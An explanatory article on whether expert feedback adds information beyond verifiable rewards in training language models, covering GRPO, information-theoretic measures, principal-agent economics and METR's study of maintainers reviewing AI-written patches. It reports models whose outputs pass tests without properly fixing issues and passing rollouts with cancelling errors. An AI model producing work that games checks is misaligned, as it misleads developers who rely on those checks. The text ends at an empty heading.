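# Does Expert Feedback Add Information Beyond Verifiable Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models, and How Can It Be Tested?

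## What verifiable rewards and expert feedback are

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fine-tunes a language model using scores that a program assigns to its outputs. The program compares a final answer with an answer key, runs code against a set of tests, or checks a formal proof. Expert feedback is a judgement of a model's outputs by someone qualified in their subject, such as a physician reading medical advice or a mathematician reading a proof. Expert feedback costs far more per output than running a program, so anyone who trains a model has reason to ask what it adds.

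### Prompt, rollouts, reward, update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The prompt is the state, the whole output is the action, and the model is the policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs given the prompt. A rollout is one complete output that the policy produces during training.

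In each training step, the policy produces several rollouts for every prompt in a batch, and each rollout receives a numerical reward. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward rollouts more probable and low-reward ones less probable. The rewards are the only training signal, so nobody has to show the policy a correct solution.

How far each rollout moves the weights depends on the algorithm. The usual choice for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If rollout $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the rewards in its group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

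$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the policy receives the prompt "What is the sum of the first 100 odd numbers?", whose reference answer is 10,000, and produces these four rollouts.

| Rollout | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pairs 1 with 199, 3 with 197 and so on: 50 pairs of 200 | 10,000 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | Notices that 1, 1+3 and 1+3+5 are squares, and guesses 100² | 10,000 | 1 | +0.58 |
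| C | Claims there are 50 terms with an average of 200 | 10,000 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | Adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 | 5,050 | 0 | −1.73 |

With three of the four rollouts correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation (dividing by four, not three) is 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets 0.25/0.433, or +0.58, and the wrong one gets −0.75/0.433, or −1.73. If only one of the four had been correct, it would have gotten +1.73 and the others −0.58, because a rollout with the rarer outcome in its group gets more weight.

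The update raises the probability of every token in A, B and C and lowers that of every token in D, in proportion to the advantage. GRPO clips the change to limit the size of each step, and a penalty term keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself. Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, still use the comparison within the group.

Rollout C gets the number of terms and their average wrong, both of which should be 100. The two errors cancel, so training reinforces C exactly as much as A.

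### What the checkers check

A program called a checker computes a verifiable reward. The simplest checkers match answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first widely known reasoning model, describes prompts that ask for the final answer in a fixed format, such as a box. A program then compares that answer with the reference and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. DeepSeek used this method for 26,000 mathematics questions and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Checkers can similarly test the form of a text, such as whether a certain word appears the required number of times.

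For code, the checker runs the program. DeepSeek used 17,000 problems from programming competitions, where a solution must pass hidden tests for correctness and speed. It also used 8,000 bug reports from real software projects, where the repaired code must pass the project's unit tests.

Formal proof checking is the strictest of these methods. The policy writes its proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that each inference follows. DeepSeek left ordinary written proofs out of its training data because they have no such checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also uses "verifier" for language models that compare an output with a reference answer. This is a loose use of the word, since such a model makes a judgment more than it applies fixed rules. Checkers of every kind sometimes accept wrong outputs and reject correct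 ones.

Researchers were already training models on matched answers in mathematics and on the results of running code before *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the term RLVR. In the existing method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a function that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct output and 0 otherwise. It used about 30,000 prompts and trained with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean reward. OpenAI had released o1 two months before *Tulu 3*, and that release began the wave of reasoning models, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025). *DeepSeek-R1* then combined verifiable rewards with GRPO in January 2025 and made the approach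 popular.

According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models were built on RLVR by October 2026. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant way of training such models after pre-training. RLVR is rarely used alone, though. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent general-purpose models with public weights go through both RLHF and RLVR, because only some of the tasks users bring have an answer key.

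### The forms of expert feedback

RLHF usually takes preferences from any willing annotator. Expert feedback comes only from people who know the subject, and it can include more than preferences. A mathematics teacher might give the following feedback on the odd-number problem.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Score | Rollout C: 3 out of 10 |
| Preference | A is better than C |
| Step marks | In C, "50 terms" is wrong, "average of 200" is wrong, "50 × 200 = 10,000" is right |
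| Rubric | States 10,000 (5 points); uses 100 terms (2 points); gives a valid reason for the sum (3 points) |
| Critique | "You halved the count and doubled the average, so the errors cancel." |
| Correction | C rewritten with 100 terms and an average of 100 |
| Example text | A full solution in the teacher's own words |

Forms of expert feedback differ in how much they convey and how hard they are to give consistently. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a five-point scale is difficult to calibrate across people, so one rater may give a 3 where another gives a 4. Preferences avoid this problem because raters only have to rank the answers. Liu and colleagues add that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. However, a preference such as "A is better than C" doesn't include the rater's reasons.

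The teacher can write a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) or an example text before the policy has produced anything. The other kinds of feedback, such as a critique, require an output to respond to.

### Three routes to the policy

The most direct way to use expert feedback is to make the expert's score the reward, but this is seldom practical. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its first model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, each using 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. That comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. If experts spent ten minutes on each rollout, scoring them all would take about 440 people a working year. The experts also couldn't score rollouts in advance, because the current policy generates each batch during training.

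The second route therefore collects a limited number of judgements and trains a reward model to predict them. Developers usually take a language model, remove its output layer and put in one that returns a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. With preferences as data, the standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference in reward:

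$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}$$

A reward difference of 1 means that the output with the higher reward is preferred about 73% of the time. Training picks the function $r$ that makes the observed preferences most probable. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change them. The constant doesn't affect GRPO either, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

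A reward model can be trained without any human judgement. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, and the preferences came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair four times.

The third route is an LLM judge, a language model that receives a prompt asking it to score outputs. Left to itself it supplies its own opinion. Given an expert's rubric, it applies the expert's criteria to as many rollouts as the training run needs. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward as

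$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the output meets it and 0 if not. Under the teacher's rubric above, an accurate judge would give A a reward of 1.0, B 0.7, C 0.5 and D 0.2. Their GRPO advantages are then +1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. The update now pushes C down, where the answer key alone pushed it up.

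Gunjal and colleagues point out that an answer key is a special case of a rubric, with $k = 1$ and $c_1$ as the match with the reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the same GRPO loop for fully and partly verifiable tasks, and its reward reduces to RLVR when a program can verify every criterion.

How much expertise reaches the policy this way depends on who wrote the rubric. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses those rubrics for training. A judge receives the prompt, the answer and the criteria, then marks yes or no for each criterion. Some criteria subtract points when the answer meets them. For their own medical and scientific datasets, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics from reference answers, which they used in place of an expert's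 input.

Developers can also convert feedback into another form before training on it. Wang and colleagues had a language model turn people's written comments into yes-or-no criteria ("accuracy of information: yes") and trained reward models on those. With corrections and example texts, developers can do without a reward and train the model to reproduce the text, as DeepSeek did with reasoning traces that human annotators had rewritten in a more conversational style. Developers can also combine such imitation with a checker, the subject of *Right in the Right Way* (2026).

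### The expert inside the checker

Verifiable rewards can also rely on human work. Someone worked out that the odd numbers sum to 10,000 and put it in the answer key. DeepSeek's mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, whose setters had already worked out the answers. For many of its programming problems, the official tests were not public, so DeepSeek had a language model write candidate tests and checked them against submissions that had already been judged correct or incorrect. It discarded tests that failed correct submissions, and from the rest selected tests that exposed flaws in incorrect ones.

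The comparison is between expert work done once, about the prompt, and expert work about what the policy wrote. Rubrics don't fit neatly into either category. A physician who writes a rubric does much the same job as someone who sets an exam. The difference is mostly in the grading, because a program can apply an answer key, but a reader has to judge a criterion such as "gives a valid reason for the sum."

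### Three questions that need separate answers

"Does expert feedback help?" runs together at least three questions.

One question is whether expert judgements contain information about the quality of an output that the checker's verdict lacks. Researchers can study this without training a model, because it concerns only the judgements and the outputs. A teacher who marks C down knows something that isn't in the answer key, but one who only glances at the last line of each rollout gives the same verdicts as the key and costs more.

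Another question is whether training can use the information in expert feedback. A reward model may fail to learn the distinction that the expert drew, a judge may misapply the criterion, and GRPO in its usual form reduces the feedback to one number per rollout. *Tulu 3* found that adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave worse results than using the verifiable reward alone. That result covers one reward model in one training setup, so it doesn't settle whether the judgements behind such a model held useful information. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists it as a basic open question when binary verifiable rewards are statistically sufficient and when richer supervision is necessary.

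The last question is whether the gain from expert feedback justifies its cost, given that the same money could buy more prompts, more computation or a better checker. For example, requiring each rollout to state the number of terms as well as the sum, and listing the correct number, 100, in the answer key, would catch rollout C at almost no cost. Expert judgement could therefore be informative and usable but still be a worse use of the money than improving the checker.

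## When a second signal carries extra information

Information theory has a measure for what an expert's judgement adds to a checker's verdict. It relates three quantities that belong to each output. $Q$ is target quality, meaning what the trainer actually wants the output to be. $V$ is the checker's verdict and $E$ is the expert's feedback, and both measure $Q$ imperfectly. The extra information in the feedback is the conditional mutual information

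$$I(Q;E \mid V) = H(Q \mid V) - H(Q \mid V, E)$$

The vertical bar means "given". $H(Q \mid V)$ is the average uncertainty about quality that remains for someone who knows the verdict, and $H(Q \mid V, E)$ is what remains for someone who knows the verdict and the feedback. The difference is never negative. Its unit is the bit, and for a yes-or-no quantity that is "yes" with probability $p$ the uncertainty, or entropy, is

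$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.47 bits when one of two answers has a 90% chance, and 0 bits when the answer is certain.

The measure is common in reinforcement learning theory. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses it to quantify how many bits a new observation adds to what an agent already knows about its environment, and *IAPO* (2026) uses it to quantify how much each token in a chain of reasoning contributes to the correct answer.

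### A worked example

Suppose the policy writes 100 outputs, and a thorough review later establishes which ones are good.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fails the check | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Before the check, each output has a 30% chance of being good, so the uncertainty is $H(0.3) = 0.88$ bits. No failing output is good, so a failed check leaves no uncertainty. An output that passes has a 50% chance of being good, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Since 60% of outputs pass, the average remaining uncertainty is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.60$ bits, and the check removes 0.28 of the original 0.88 bits.

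Now an expert grades the same outputs without seeing the verdicts. The expert is right 85% of the time, on good and bad outputs alike. Among the 60 outputs that passed, those the expert approves have an 85% chance of being good and those the expert rejects have a 15% chance. Either way, the uncertainty drops from 1 bit to $H(0.15)$, or 0.61 bits. The expert's grade therefore removes 0.39 bits of uncertainty from each passing output and none from the failing ones, so the extra information is $0.6 \times 0.39$, or about 0.23 bits per output. An average of 0.37 bits of uncertainty per output remains after both signals.

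On their own, the expert's grades would give 0.33 bits, more than the checker's 0.28. But about 0.10 of those 0.33 bits repeat information already in the checker's verdict, so the grades add only about 0.23 bits to it. The expert's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much information the expert adds.

The figure also depends on the policy. Suppose training raises the pass rate until all 100 outputs pass, but still only half are good. The verdict now gives no information because it is the same for every output, while the same expert adds 0.39 bits. An estimate made at the start of training may therefore be very inaccurate by the end.

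One bit of information about whether a drug dose is dangerous counts the same as one bit about whether a paragraph is clumsy, unless the trainer builds the difference in importance into $Q$.

### When the expert adds nothing

The extra information is zero if, for example, $V$ determines $Q$. If the trainer wants only the correct sum of the first 100 odd numbers, and the answer key is right, then rollout C, whose two errors cancel, is as good as rollout A. $H(Q \mid V)$ is already 0, so no expert can lower it.

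Extra information is also zero when $E$ depends on the output only through $V$, as with the teacher who glances at the last line of each rollout or a reviewer who approves a file because it is marked "passed". Such reviewers may be competent, and their grades may correlate well with quality, but the correlation comes entirely from the verdict. More often, a visible verdict probably sways the expert only somewhat, which is still a good reason to hide verdicts from graders.

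The measure is zero whenever good and bad outputs with the same verdict receive the same distribution of feedback. This includes both cases above, as well as an expert who reads every line closely but marks only matters of taste that the trainer doesn't care about.

### Estimating the quantity from graded outputs

Estimating $I(Q;E \mid V)$ requires a sample of outputs with $Q$, $E$ and $V$ recorded for each. The only model training needed is fitting two predictors.

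1. Split the outputs into a fitting set and a held-out set, keeping all rollouts for one prompt on the same side.
2. On the fitting set, build a predictor of $Q$ from $V$ alone. With a pass-or-fail verdict this is just two numbers, the share of good outputs among passes and among failures.
3. Build a second predictor of $Q$ from $V$ and $E$ together.
4. Score both on the held-out set by log loss, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to the true value of $Q$.
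5. Subtract the second loss from the first.

The subtraction works because log loss has a known floor. A predictor that uses the true probabilities has an expected loss of exactly $H(Q \mid V)$, or $H(Q \mid V, E)$ if it also sees the feedback. Any other predictor pays a penalty $D$, which grows with the distance between its probabilities and the true ones. In expectation, then,

$$L_V - L_{VE} = I(Q;E \mid V) + D_V - D_{VE}$$

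$D_V$ is close to 0 because two shares are easy to estimate. $D_{VE}$ can be large when $E$ is a written critique and the predictor misreads it, which makes the estimate too low. A result near zero may therefore mean that the expert added nothing or that the predictor was poor. Scoring on held-out data guards against an estimate that is too high, because a predictor with more inputs can always fit chance patterns in its training data.

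In the worked example, the losses would be about 0.60 and 0.37 bits. If the outputs are independent, the difference of 0.23 bits has a standard error of about 0.07 with 100 held-out outputs and about 0.03 with 500. The predictors should never assign a probability of 0 to an output being good after it fails the check, because a single good output that failed the check in the held-out set would make the loss infinite.

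The harder problem is finding a source for $Q$ that is independent of $E$. If the same expert's grades serve as both, the second predictor is automatically perfect, and the estimate measures only how unpredictable the grades are once the verdict is known. In the worked example, that is 0.84 bits, more than the 0.60 bits of uncertainty about quality that the checker left. An expert who graded by tossing a coin would give an estimate of one full bit. Better sources are a separate panel, a much slower examination of each output, or a later outcome such as whether the code broke in use. A panel with the same training as the expert may share the expert's mistakes, which inflates the estimate. Mistakes unrelated to the expert's lower it, from 0.23 to 0.14 bits if the panel is right 90% of the time.

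Anyone planning to train with GRPO should also give both predictors the prompt's identity or its average success rate. An expert's grades may mainly show which prompts are hard. That information helps predict $Q$ across the whole sample, but GRPO removes it by subtracting each prompt's mean reward.

### Holmström's informativeness principle

Economists reached the same condition while studying how to pay employees. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) considers an employer who can't observe an employee's effort $a$ and bases pay on a payoff $x$ that depends on both effort and luck. Holmstrom asks when a contract that also uses a second signal $y$, such as a supervisor's report, can make both parties strictly better off than the best contract that uses $x$ alone.

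The answer is that $y$ is worthless exactly when the joint probability density of the two signals factors as

$$f(x, y; a) = g(x, y)\, h(x; a)$$

Effort appears only in the factor that contains $x$ alone, so anyone who knows $x$ learns nothing more about effort from $y$. Statisticians call such an $x$ a sufficient statistic for effort. If effort is treated as random, the condition is the same as $I(a; y \mid x) = 0$. This is the measure defined above, with effort $a$ in place of target quality, the payoff $x$ in place of the verdict, and the second signal $y$ in place of the expert. In every other case $y$ has positive value, however noisy it is.

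Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some components are outside his control. If an inspection can show which component failed, the best contract pays him more for the same running time if the failure wasn't his fault. The inspection changes what the employer can infer about the repairman's work from the running time, which the employer already knew.

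The result assumes that the employee dislikes effort and risk, both parties agree on the probabilities, the second signal is free, and the contract may take any form. The proof also uses a shortcut called the first-order approach, which replaces the employee's choice of effort with the condition that a small change in effort wouldn't benefit him. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, show that an informative signal can be worthless when the shortcut is invalid, but only for exact combinations of parameter values that together have probability zero.

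The theorem assumes a paid worker who dislikes effort, so it does not prove anything about using GRPO to train a language model. Its condition still carries over, as do two of Holmstrom's qualifications. First, if the employer can only use a limited class of contracts, an informative signal may not improve any of them. GRPO in its usual form is limited in this way because it accepts only one number per rollout. Second, the principle does not establish how valuable the signal is, and the value may be negligible.

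An additional signal can never have negative value for an employer who uses signals optimally because, as teaching slides from Duke University (2025) point out, the employer can always ignore it. A trainer who adds a reward model's scores to the reward at a fixed weight isn't ignoring them, so they can make results worse, as they did in *Tulu 3*.

### When the measured task crowds out the rest

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee who makes several kinds of effort, some of which nobody can measure, rather than the single kind in Holmström's model. Its main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills that tests measure.

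In their model the teacher chooses an amount of effort for each task, at a personal cost that depends on both amounts. The tests report effort on basic skills plus random error, and pay is a fixed sum plus $\alpha_1$ times the measured result. If the second task can't be measured at all and the teacher gives some effort to both, the best rate of pay is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

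Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the school, $r$ is the teacher's aversion to risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in the tests. The $C$ terms are second derivatives of the teacher's cost. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much effort the teacher gives up on the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one.

Suppose both tasks are worth 1 per unit and each unit of test preparation displaces 0.8 units of other teaching. Even with perfectly accurate tests ($\sigma^2 = 0$), the best pay rate is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, rather than the full value of 1. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the displacement is negative and the best rate rises above 1.

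Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best rate is zero. A home contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail, which the owner can't. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality is best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. The result requires that the two kinds of attention are perfect substitutes for the contractor and that contractors willingly do some work without a bonus.

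That last assumption fails for a policy in training. If every rollout gets the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the weights don't change. The closest equivalent of a fixed fee is leaving the policy as it was, and the practical equivalent of a low rate is a lower weight on the verdict or a shorter training run. The assumption about competition is more plausible. The penalty for straying from the reference copy limits how far the policy can move, so changes that help it pass the check may leave less room for other changes. But training on correct answers could equally improve the reasoning behind them, so this needs to be tested by experiment.

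The multitask model suggests a benefit of expert feedback that the 0.23-bit figure does not include. In the model, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives on competing tasks should be. If an expert measures the qualities that the checker misses, even roughly, the trainer can optimize harder against the checker with less damage to those qualities.

### Knowing what is good and knowing how to improve

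$I(Q;E \mid V)$ measures only what feedback reveals about whether an output is good. By this measure, the expert in the worked example adds no information on the 40 failures, because they are certainly bad, even though they are the outputs that most need work. Rollout D added the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A teacher's comment to "add only the odd numbers" wouldn't change anyone's estimate of D's quality, but it would narrow down what a better output looks like. In principle, the same formula could measure this guidance by replacing $Q$ with the change that would fix the output, but most outputs have many possible fixes, which makes the quantity much harder to estimate.

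A binary reward carries little information. If a rollout succeeds with probability $p$, its reward contains at most $H(p)$ bits, which is 1 bit when half the rollouts succeed and about 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) presents this as puzzling because every token in pre-training supplies its own error signal, whereas a rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and end in a single number.

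Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates the most information that rewards could provide over a whole training run, counting one bit per rollout as the maximum. One of its experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. By the same count, the 5.3 million rollouts of DeepSeek's R1-Zero gave at most 5.3 million bits.

If reinforcement learning takes in so little information, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store it. The company then tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices instead. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, LoRA with the smallest possible matrices, about 3 million parameters on a model of 8 billion, worked as well as training all the weights.

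Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, place written critiques between this single bit and a full worked solution. A critique can locate the error, name the constraint the output broke, or suggest a repair, and it takes less work to write than a solution. Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, formalize the value of such outside help by studying an agent that can learn either from its own trial and error or by querying an external source. They prove upper and lower bounds on regret, the reward lost while learning, in terms of the bits the agent accumulates. These bounds show that outside information can replace some of the failed attempts.

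GRPO also has a problem that comes from its comparison within groups. If all the rollouts for a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the weights. For a group of $G$ rollouts that each succeed independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, this probability is 0.43, almost all of it from groups in which every rollout fails. For $p = 0.01$ it is 0.92, so a prompt that the policy rarely solves is wasted more than 90% of the time. Prompts that the policy almost always solves are wasted just as often.

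In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite search queries so that a retrieval system would find the passage with the answer. With a pass-or-fail reward and groups of eight rewrites, rewards varied within only 6.5% of groups. With a reward that combined a graded retrieval score and an LLM judge using an experts' rubric, they varied within 44%. The paper also reports that 18% of groups under the pass-or-fail reward contained only failures. If the 6.5% and 18% figures describe the same rollouts, every rewrite succeeded in most of the groups without variation.

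GRPO needs variation in reward to learn, but that variation need not carry information about quality. Adding a random number to each reward would give every group a gradient, but not a useful one. Part of the new variation in the Vanguard reward came from the graded retrieval score, which a program computes without an expert. Larger groups also help without an expert, though they take proportionally more computation. With 32 rollouts, the probability of a group without variation at $p = 0.1$ falls from 0.43 to 0.03. DAPO, a GRPO variant that Bansal and colleagues mention, resamples the groups without variation. The expert's distinctive contribution would be to rank a group of failures correctly, so that the policy moves toward the near misses.

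### The case against

If the trainer only wants the model to pass the check, $Q$ equals $V$ and an expert's opinion can't add information about quality. In a programming competition, for example, a contestant wins by passing the hidden tests, and an elegant program that fails them is worth nothing. An expert's opinion can add information when the check stands in for a broader goal. Few people want a model that can only produce the right sum for the odd numbers; they want one whose method will also work on the next problem, and by that standard C is worse than A. Because the value of the expert's opinion depends on what the trainer wants, $Q$ should be defined before collecting any feedback. Even when passing the check is the only goal, a critique can show the policy how to pass it.

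Another objection concerns the reward model, which is usually trained on expert labels and then used to train the policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't create information about its source. A reward model can therefore lose information from the labels but can't add any, and scoring new rollouts with it adds no new expert judgements. The paper also proves that, under idealized conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preferences. These conditions include perfect optimization and a set of possible reward models that exactly matches the set of possible policies.

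Swamy and colleagues' experiments came out differently. They used human preferences between summaries to compare direct fitting with a two-stage method, keeping the same starting model, data and optimizer. In the two-stage method, a reward model ranked 25 new outputs per prompt, and the policy trained on the top and bottom ones. This method clearly won when GPT-4o judged the summaries. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new outputs barely improved the result, which counts against the idea that more samples make optimization easier. The explanation their tests did not rule out is that recognizing a good summary is simpler than writing one. If so, it is easier to learn a good reward model from the preferences than a good policy, and optimizing against that reward model narrows the search. The later abstract of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes the benefit as needing less data.

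So a lossy step can still be the better way to use labels. The inequality also compares the reward model with the expert's labels, but the question here is how it compares with the checker. Suppose a reward model matches the 85% expert's verdicts nine times in ten, with random errors. It keeps about 0.14 of the 0.23 bits that the expert adds beyond the checker. A reward model also starts from a pretrained language model, so it may contain information about quality that was never in the labels. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the information comes from another source, but it shouldn't be counted as the expert's contribution.

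The most serious objection is that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, which would take little information. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that current RLVR doesn't produce fundamentally new patterns of reasoning and that the trained models stay within the limits of their base models. The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Training raises pass@1, but with large $k$ the base model often does as well or better. Choosing one of a million existing strategies takes only about 20 bits, which even a very crude reward could eventually supply.

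The evidence is mixed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves the model on simple sub-tasks it can already solve until it can chain them into reasoning it couldn't do before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RLVR tends to stay within the base model's limits, and attributes this to problems with no correct rollout, which leave nothing to reinforce. Its title claims that a curriculum can extend those limits, which would mean they depend partly on the training method.

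Even if the elicitation view is entirely right, and a few bits are therefore enough to select a strategy, the checker still determines which strategies those bits select. The policy can already produce both the sound derivation in A and the cancelling errors in C, and the answer key gives them the same reward. Another million verdicts would give a more precise estimate of how often each method passes, but they wouldn't distinguish between two methods that both pass. An expert's judgement could do so with very little data. If passing outputs are nearly always sound, though, that judgement adds little, and the answer key is good enough.

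Feedback that shows how to improve also has a role under the elicitation view. When the policy never samples a correct solution, the checker has none to select, and an expert who ranks the samples can only choose among failures. A correction or worked example can add a solution to training that the policy would not have found.

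## What automatic checks miss

Expert judgement can add information about quality only where outputs that get the same verdict from an automatic check differ in quality. To find out how often passing outputs are bad, someone has to read them. Researchers who did this for software patches and mathematical solutions found that the share that were bad ranged from under a tenth to nearly all, depending on the model and the difficulty of the task.

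### Patches that pass the tests

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which open-source maintainers reviewed patches written by language models. Maintainers are the developers who decide what goes into a project's code.

The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 Python projects. A model gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The checker runs the tests that came with the original human fix, along with older tests that should pass both before and after the fix. The patch must pass all of these tests, which the model never sees. DeepSeek used the same kind of checker for its 8,000 bug reports.

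METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had passed 265 of them, and METR included the 31 that failed to check whether the tests had wrongly rejected any. A maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

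The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written a patch, though METR acknowledges that they may sometimes have guessed. METR did tell them that the patches had passed an automated grader, because the maintainers couldn't run a project's usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code. Knowing this may have made them more lenient, and so may METR's instruction to ignore missing tests. Both would make the measured gap too small.

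METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected patches were close to acceptable, as the maintainers rated about 85% of all the human patches at least 80% of the way there. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

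The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many passing AI patches the maintainers accepted. Five models each attempted 95 issues, and 265 of the 475 attempts passed, or about 56%. Subtracting 34.9 points leaves 21%, so the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed. They accepted 68% of the human patches. Since the human patches had all passed too, the maintainers were responding to something the tests don't measure. The projects had already merged the human patches, independently of these four reviewers. That makes the difference harder to dismiss as the reviewers' personal taste, although they may have recognized some of the human patches.

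The adjusted gap appears in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could reflect either a strict reviewer or weak tests.

Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor (verbose, for example, or at odds with the project's standards). The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate. Many more of its patches passed the tests, but maintainers rejected the additional ones for poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models. The change from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 is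 what one would expect from training against tests alone, but METR didn't study how the companies trained their models, and other explanations are possible.

METR doesn't claim that models are unable to write acceptable patches, because each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers revise their work after review. METR also expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. If so, the models already have the ability, and the missing information is mostly what the project's maintainers want, which may take few bits to convey. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but METR treats this as weak evidence because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the best model at each date is included. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap between the two rates is unknown for current models.

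METR's *Research Update* (2025) is an earlier and smaller study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The model passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a project could merge unchanged, but only four of the 15 had passed the tests. If maintainers would accept 38% of passing patches, a sample of four would contain no acceptable patch about 15% of the time, so the two studies don't conflict.

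The 2025 tasks were also much bigger. The human fixes changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. The reviewers counted missing tests as a fault. METR estimated that the four passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the average time the original authors had spent on a task.

### Correct patches that fail the tests

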